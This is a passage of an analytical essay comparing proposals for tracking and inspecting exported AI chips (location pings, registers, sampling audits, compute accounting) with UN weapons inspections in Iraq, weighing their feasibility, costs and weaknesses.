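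UNSCOM, by comparison, made over 700 inspections in Iraq alone in six months of 1997, and it could enter sites without notice. A BIS officer has no legal authority in Malaysia and needs the consent of the company and its government. BIS does have leverage over future sales. After a failed or inconclusive check, it can put the company on a watch list or deny it American goods.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 posts, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). The budget request gave Kessler reason to stress the shortage, but Congress's audit office, GAO, has also found weaknesses in staffing. It found that BIS's budget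 roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term plan for the staff the bureau needed. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO warned that employees of the department's trade-promotion arm do some of the checks, and that their duties may conflict with policing sales.

More money would bring more visits. It would not by itself tell an officer who is renting the chips that evening from another country.

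### What the diversion cases show

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language article by a Russian state outlet, takes this from an NBC report. The alleged value of the goods far exceeds the roughly $324 million in penalties that BIS counted for all export offences in 2025. The Justice Department had already described several cases in which American chips were sold to one company and then went on to China. In such cases the record of the first sale can be accurate, but the second sale goes unrecorded.

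Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was an Nvidia customer, is at an earlier stage. The US government has reportedly wanted to put it on a list of companies that need special permission to buy American goods. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that a senator cited Megaspeed's relationship with Nvidia in support of stricter controls. Chip exports to Singapore did not need a licence until November 2026, so investigators of earlier sales there may have to rely on company files and shipping papers, with no licence application to show what the buyer promised.

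Other evidence comes from outside the trade records. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese AI models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell-generation chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. If the finding is right, Chinese developers used such chips, but not necessarily in China. They could have rented them abroad, which BIS's published opinions appeared to allow at the time. BIS now says that some of these arrangements were always illegal, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

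### Location verification

Location verification is meant to track chips after delivery by having them respond to queries. The method lawmakers have discussed most uses "pings". A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

The result is a limit on distance. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. The message has to go out and back, so

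*greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.*

If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by fibre, or 600 if the signal travelled through a vacuum. Both limits rule out China, whose nearest territory is well over 1,500 kilometres from the city, but not Singapore. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit by fibre is 2,000 kilometres, which includes part of southern China. Real networks take indirect routes and add delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. Queries from several servers narrow the area further.

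The method can therefore often confirm which country a chip is in, but it is far too coarse to identify a building. Usefully, delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer. A chip that stops responding gives no location, but that is a reason to send someone to check. Like the fermenters at Iraq's Daura vaccine plant, a chip that a Malaysian company has rented to a Chinese one has never moved, so it passes every test.

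The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some such check compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable. The department could choose pings, or periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The requirement would seem to cover chips already abroad only if they were re-exported or transferred.

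By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Both houses still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it.

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed considerably. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, but put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes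 that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but a customer's acceptance of the software does not show how well tracking would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

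### Objections and replies

The industry association also feared that the bill would cost American companies export sales. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledged that they would profit from the bill. Their argument is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where BIS now has to decide case by case whether to trust the buyer, and a working location check might make it more willing to approve sales. It is weaker for China, where the government was already turning licensed chips away.

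Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects by contrast that the bill is too weak. Its audits need only be "periodic", so an operator that knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand. The department could make audits unannounced, but the bill doesn't require it, and UNSCOM's experience supports her on the value of surprise. She also thinks a year is too long to wait.

Beijing objects mainly on security grounds. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden functions for tracking them or shutting them down remotely, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied it, and the following month its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. He accepted optional software that the user controls,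 such as the feature for finding a lost phone.

That distinction is harder to apply to Fleet Intelligence now that Nvidia makes it a condition for some foreign customers. Still, locating a chip does not require the ability to disable it. A ping needs only a reply, and the committee's text asks for a way to verify diversion, which can be done without stopping the chip from working. The worry about disabling has some basis, however. Ansari describes published designs in which small security blocks on a chip would hold an allowance of computing that runs out unless someone with the right key renews it. He classes such metering as still needing research, and no functional prototype exists. A buyer in China or the Gulf might reasonably ask for assurance that the same key would not one day be used both to locate chips and to disable them.

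Privacy is a concern for buyers in friendly countries too. A location record shows a company's data centres and how they are growing, and the new customer checks show who rents from them. Ansari reports a proposal to collect less, under which cloud companies would count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning near a set limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. US officials could still ask for a file containing the customer's name and the scale of its computing.

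China's commerce ministry responded to the November rule on remote access by promising unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese officials had warned earlier that month that further restrictions on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, as The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports. Malaysia and Singapore buy the chips and trade heavily with China, so both China and the United States could put pressure on them over what their data centres disclose.

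## What the Iraqi system would and would not do for AI chips

If the Iraqi design were applied to AI chips, the chipmaker's government would report each shipment in advance, the buyer's government would report the same shipment, and inspectors with both reports would visit the data centre. No government has this combination today. The text Eitel sent to the Security Council in 1995 listed five things inspectors could do with such reports in Iraq. Each has a counterpart for chips, though some would work much better than others.

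### Five uses of a shipment report

In Iraq, a refused sale could point inspectors to a hidden project. A refused chip order is a weaker clue because almost any company can give a plausible reason for wanting AI chips, but it can reveal something about the buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how BIS expects sellers to ask questions when an order does not fit the customer's stated needs or the equipment does not suit the declared location. A buyer that cannot answer can try another server maker or one of many small resellers, who will not know about the refusal. Iraq also used front companies, but it had to answer for any unreported item that inspectors found in the country, whoever had ordered it. A refused chip buyer can return as a new company in another country, so a shared list of refused orders would also have to name the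 owners behind each company.

AI chips would be easier to register than the goods in Iraq were. UNSCOM stuck its own bar-coded tape on equipment, and some of the tags disappeared. AI chips already have serial numbers, and the advanced ones hold a secret key that can be used to verify their identity over a network. A register could therefore start from the maker's own list, before the chips reach any border. BIS does not yet have such a register. Its licence applications and export filings record how much a company has shipped over time but not what is in a building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but it does require them, along with half-yearly reports, from data centres that it has approved in advance.

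An inspector checks location by comparing the register with the chips in the racks. BIS officers already visit some buyers, and pings could confirm remotely which country a chip is in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS also draw serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. UNSCOM did something similar when it chose missiles that Iraq then had to gather for inspection. An owner who had sold the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

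UNSCOM could also discover a new site when goods went to an unfamiliar address. This would be valuable for chips, because outsiders know much more about who owns them than about where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it had identified housed only about 15 per cent of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. A shipment report would help only if it named the final building, and many chips go first to a server manufacturer or a distributor.

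The last use was to notice purchases beyond the buyer's needs, as UNSCOM did with growth medium. A cloud company's needs are harder to judge than a hospital's, because hospitals use a fairly predictable amount of medium and a cloud company can always claim to expect more customers. Its electricity supply is a firmer limit on how many chips it can use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 10 megawatts. If a company with a 10-megawatt building orders 30,000 of them, it cannot run them all there, and investigators can ask where the other 20,000 will go. The company might answer that it is building a second site, which an inspector can also visit.

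### Counting 10,000 chips

For example, a maker might report the serial numbers of 10,000 chips it shipped to a data centre in Malaysia, and the importer might report the same 10,000 numbers. If the importer listed only 9,700, the gap would be visible without a visit. Matching lists would show that the two parties agree about the delivery, but not whether the operator sold some of the chips a week later.

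An inspector does not need to look at every chip to find out. Suppose that a share *p* of them has gone and the inspector checks *n* serial numbers chosen at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *p* of finding the chip in place, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one missing chip, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

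| Chips on the register | Chips missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 299 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 (0.01%) | about 30,000 |

An inspector who never checks the same chip twice needs slightly fewer checks, about 294 instead of 299 for the 1 per cent shortfall. Fleet size barely affects the number of checks, which depends almost entirely on the share of chips missing. One team could therefore test a very large owner's fleet in a few days if the chips were in one place. But 5 per cent of a million chips is 50,000, enough for a large data centre, and detecting a theft of 100 chips from such a fleet takes about 30,000 checks. Sampling suits a government that worries about large diversions, but it is a poor way to catch small ones.

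The arithmetic also assumes that the operator does not know which chips the inspector will choose, or when. An operator with two sites could move chips between them unless inspectors visited both at once. It further assumes that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had set up dummy servers in place of machines already shipped to China. The prosecutors said that the dummies carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. If an inspector recognised only half of such fakes, a 5 per cent shortfall would take 119 checks to find instead of 59. A better test is to switch the chip on and have it respond using its secret key, which a dummy would not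 have.

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 90 in two years, nearly as many as the 1 per cent shortfall in the example. An operator could also hide a sale by reporting the chips as scrapped. Iraq did something similar when it overstated how many Scud missiles it had destroyed. The maker would therefore have to confirm for the register that it had received each faulty chip back.

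Avellar and Grunewald expect that asking owners to send in chips would add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make, which is right for very large fleets. By the same figures, though, a fleet of 10,000 chips needs about 45 replacements in a normal year, so one round of 59 requests would more than double the work. This is still a small burden on a company with 10,000 chips, but it would be a good deal larger if a government wanted to check for 1 per cent shortfalls several times a year.

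### What a perfect count leaves unknown

Even if inspectors found all 10,000 chips, every one genuine and in its rack, they would not know what the chips had been computing. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second in a format that developers commonly use for training. At a third of that speed, 10,000 of them would take about ten weeks to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the amount that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives for training OpenAI's GPT-4. The register would look the same if the chips had spent those ten weeks answering customers' questions. Iraq's production of botulinum toxin at the Daura vaccine plant was similarly brief.

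Biological and chemical work leaves physical traces, which gave inspectors in Iraq an advantage that chip inspectors would lack. UNSCOM dug up bombs that Iraq had destroyed in 1991 and found evidence of decontaminated botulinum toxin in two of them, according to a United Nations report of October 1997. A chip keeps no trace of a finished job. Inspectors would have only the operator's own logs and the trained model, a file that the customer can copy to another country before they arrive.

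To use a fermenter, Iraq needed staff on site, and inspectors could question them. The Iraqi forms could therefore treat the place that received a machine and the people who used it as one "end-user". With rented chips, the users may never have been near the building, and they can change from one hour to the next. A Malaysian operator could truthfully report that it owns 10,000 chips and has moved none of them while a company in another country runs every one. The new American rule on remote access is meant to cover such customers, but neither a shipment report nor a count of the chips would reveal them.

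Inspectors could find out what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for by visiting the factory, but a data centre visit would not settle what AI chips are for, because the same machines can handle both training and everyday use.

### Checking what chips do

The most developed proposal for verifying how AI chips are used is a kind of bookkeeping. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides the task into confirming that the declared uses of the chips are true and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The operator declares its jobs, and the verifier adds up the hours they took and compares the total with the hours the chips had available.

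In the example, 10,000 chips running for a 30-day month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove how 95 per cent of them were used, the remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running constantly for the month. A 5 per cent gap in the usage records can therefore hide as much computing as the theft of 5 per cent of the chips. The check on use has to be about as accurate as the chip count, and it is much harder to do.

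One way to test a declared job is to rerun part of it and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which they call a tall order. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might design code and data to fool the rerun. They also consider checking declared jobs with devices that would record the traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

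Ansari is more pessimistic about timing. Software that sorts jobs by their pattern of power and network use has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but on systems whose owners were not trying to deceive it. If the software mistook one ordinary job in twenty for AI training, an operator running 10,000 ordinary jobs a month would trigger 500 false alarms. Ansari also cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take eighteen months to four years to develop and four more years to become common enough to matter. By then there would be millions of older chips without them.

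Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding some of this by limiting the wiring instead of watching the work. An operator could closely connect a group of chips, for example 128, but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' text questions, but a large training run would become inefficient because it needs chips to exchange a lot of data. UNSCOM used the same reasoning when it told Iraq to keep the diameter of a type of missile below 600 millimetres. Inspectors can measure a missile's width or look at a cable more easily than they can establish how far the missile would fly or what the chips are computing. However, the limit would rule out some legitimate work, and inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had added a faster connection.

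Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler check, in which auditors examine how much computing a cloud company has supplied to each customer. They rate this as moderately effective. The audits would show who rented the chips and how many, the facts on which the American rule on remote access depends, but not what the customers ran on them. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and protected whistleblowing the methods that governments could use soonest, though their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Iraq's record supports both parts of that judgement. Minders interfered with interviews, yet the largest release of documents followed Hussein Kamel's defection.

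### How many makers, sites and chips

AI chips have far fewer suppliers than Iraq's weapons programmes, which had more than 200. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the international list of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. If those companies reported every chip, no new chip could enter the market unnoticed.

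The best Iraqi precedent for such a count is the accounting of Scud missiles. Iraq had imported them from one country, and their numbered parts helped UNSCOM account for all but two, although that took six years. Chips are easier to count at the factory but harder to count afterwards, because several companies may own them before they reach a data centre.

The Joint Unit received about 125 notifications in two years, whereas there are now 20.2 million AI chips. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of tracking chips, since one notification could cover many items and a computer can easily store 20 million serial numbers. The number of places to visit is what limits inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world that use more than 10 megawatts. UNSCOM had just over 300 sites under regular monitoring in 1997. If inspectors visited each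 large data centre four times a year, as UNSCOM did with its sites, they would make between about 1,300 and 5,300 visits a year. BIS made 1,840 checks on all kinds of goods in 2025. Its present staff could not come close to making 5,300 visits, but a few governments could pay for that many. Not all of these data centres hold AI chips, though the estimate probably also leaves out some Chinese ones.

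Smaller sites are a much harder problem. The same estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. A 0.1-megawatt site can run about 100 H100s and fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every one below that size. Only four sites were in the smaller group, so this is weak evidence of exactly where detection fails. But it fits the physical explanation that the large cooling plants visible from above are uneconomic at small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

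A chip inspectorate could keep its workload manageable by looking only at large sites, but it would miss small ones. UNSCOM faced a similar choice over its biological list, which covered thousands of items in ordinary laboratories. Missing small sites matters more if an operator could train a dangerous model on chips spread across many of them, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become easier.

Import reports also miss chips that a country makes and uses itself, and China has its own makers of AI chips. UNSCOM had the same trouble with the missile engines that Iraq built at home. Iraq said it had destroyed nine truckloads of engine parts and related items at a site called Al Alam. When UNSCOM dug there in September 1997, it found only 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components that Iraq had declared, and everything it recovered fit in one 12-ton truck. To count Chinese chips, inspectors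 would need access to Chinese factories, and export rules cannot give them that access.

### Registers, cameras and inspectors on paper

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and recorded which measures each included.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Register of where chips are | 7 |
| Inspectors at data centres | 7 |
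| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
| Rerunning declared computing jobs | 3 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | 2 |
| Limits on cloud access for countries outside the agreement | 1 |

The eight are not independent, since Scher was an author of two and Koopmanschap helped to write a third, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Even so, the researchers agree on counting hardware and pay much less attention to the customer who rents it from abroad.

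They agree less about what to track. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and small sites can increasingly work together. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that tracking new chips would work, but point out that it does nothing about chips already sold. They found that the proposals paid less attention to hidden sites, and expect the search for these to be the first part of any agreement to fail as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. Iraq offers some support for their concern, since UNSCOM had to visit sites to find the older equipment that Iraq had not declared.

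The proposals also differ greatly in scale. Baker and colleagues want to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. No satellite could find so few, so the limit would depend on tracking chips from the factory, on intelligence and on people reporting violations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

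Avellar and Grunewald's proposal is the most practical because it is limited to what governments could introduce in about a year. They would combine continuous location checks with occasional video inspections and reserve site visits for risky exports or suspicious results. They prefer private auditors accredited by BIS to a large new government staff, although BIS has no accreditation system yet. Auditors would be quicker to recruit than UNSCOM's borrowed experts. But if the exporter or the data centre chose and paid them, they would have a reason to overlook problems, and BIS would have to recheck some of their work.

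The same two authors cite UNSCOM's cameras at Iraq's missile test stands as a precedent for monitoring data centres remotely. The technical comparison is reasonable, and they add precautions that UNSCOM did not need in 1993, such as cameras that sign their pictures and unpredictable instructions to staff, to guard against AI-generated video. However, Iraq kept UNSCOM's cameras switched off for weeks after agreeing to their installation, and in 1997 it moved equipment out of their view. A signed picture proves that the camera is genuine, but it cannot reveal chips in a room where the owner has not allowed a camera.

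Their other lesson from Iraq is the IAEA's failure to detect the nuclear weapons programme before 1991, when it was inspecting mainly the facilities that Iraq had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes this failure as the main reason why states later accepted wider inspection powers. A chip register could lead to the same mistake, because inspectors who sample from it check only the chips it lists. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) instead takes its examples from the inspectors of the chemical weapons treaty and from the American and Soviet missile treaties. UNSCOM's system is closer to most of the chip proposals than these treaties are, because it combined import reports with factory visits to follow civilian goods after a sale.

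### Inspection as a condition of sale

Iraq had no legal choice about inspections, because the Security Council imposed them after a war, and Resolution 1051 bound every supplier. Malaysia and the Gulf states are under no such order, so their governments can refuse to let inspectors into data centres. Belfield proposes making access a condition of sale. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose AI regulation had passed a new international agency's checks could import the most advanced chips.

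This would be fairly effective because buyers want chips repeatedly. A company that needs the next generation has a reason to keep letting inspectors check its current chips, and with so few chipmakers, it cannot easily buy elsewhere. Some buyers already accept conditions, including the data centres that send BIS inventory reports and the foreign customers that must install Nvidia's tracking software. Sellers could also gain, since Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on use could replace some bans on whole countries and let American companies sell more. Italy's delegate made much the same argument about Iraq in the UN Security Council in 1996.

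Iraq's behaviour suggests that trade mattered as much as compulsion. It made its main concessions while hoping for an end to the oil embargo, and after the Security Council removed the limit on its oil exports in 1999, it admitted no monitoring inspectors for almost three years. Making inspections a condition of chip sales would have the same weakness if buyers came to believe that passing inspections would not get them more chips, or that they would get the chips anyway.

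A contract is also harder to enforce after delivery. Under Resolution 1051, Iraq had to give up any listed item it failed to report. A chip seller could write a similar rule into a contract, but would need a court in the buyer's country to enforce it, and the buyer would keep using the chips in the meantime. The seller could refuse the next order, which would worry a growing cloud company but hardly affect a front company that never planned a second purchase. Remote disabling would give the seller more power, but it is the feature foreign buyers fear most.

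Resale creates another gap, because if the Malaysian operator in the example sells 500 chips, the new owner has signed nothing. American law still applies to the chips, but Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to follow them through foreign companies without the cooperation of foreign governments. Under their scheme, the inspector would learn that 500 chips were gone and could penalise the operator, but might not learn who had them. A new condition of sale also would not cover the millions of chips that companies have already bought, unless their owners accepted it in order to buy more.

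Making inspection a condition of buying chips has the least effect on China, the country that most concerns Washington. China's government was already turning away American chips that Chinese companies had permission to buy, so it is very unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to obtain them. Inspection in China would have to come from an agreement in which the United States also opened its data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose. In Iraq's case, the states that sent inspectors did not have to admit any themselves.
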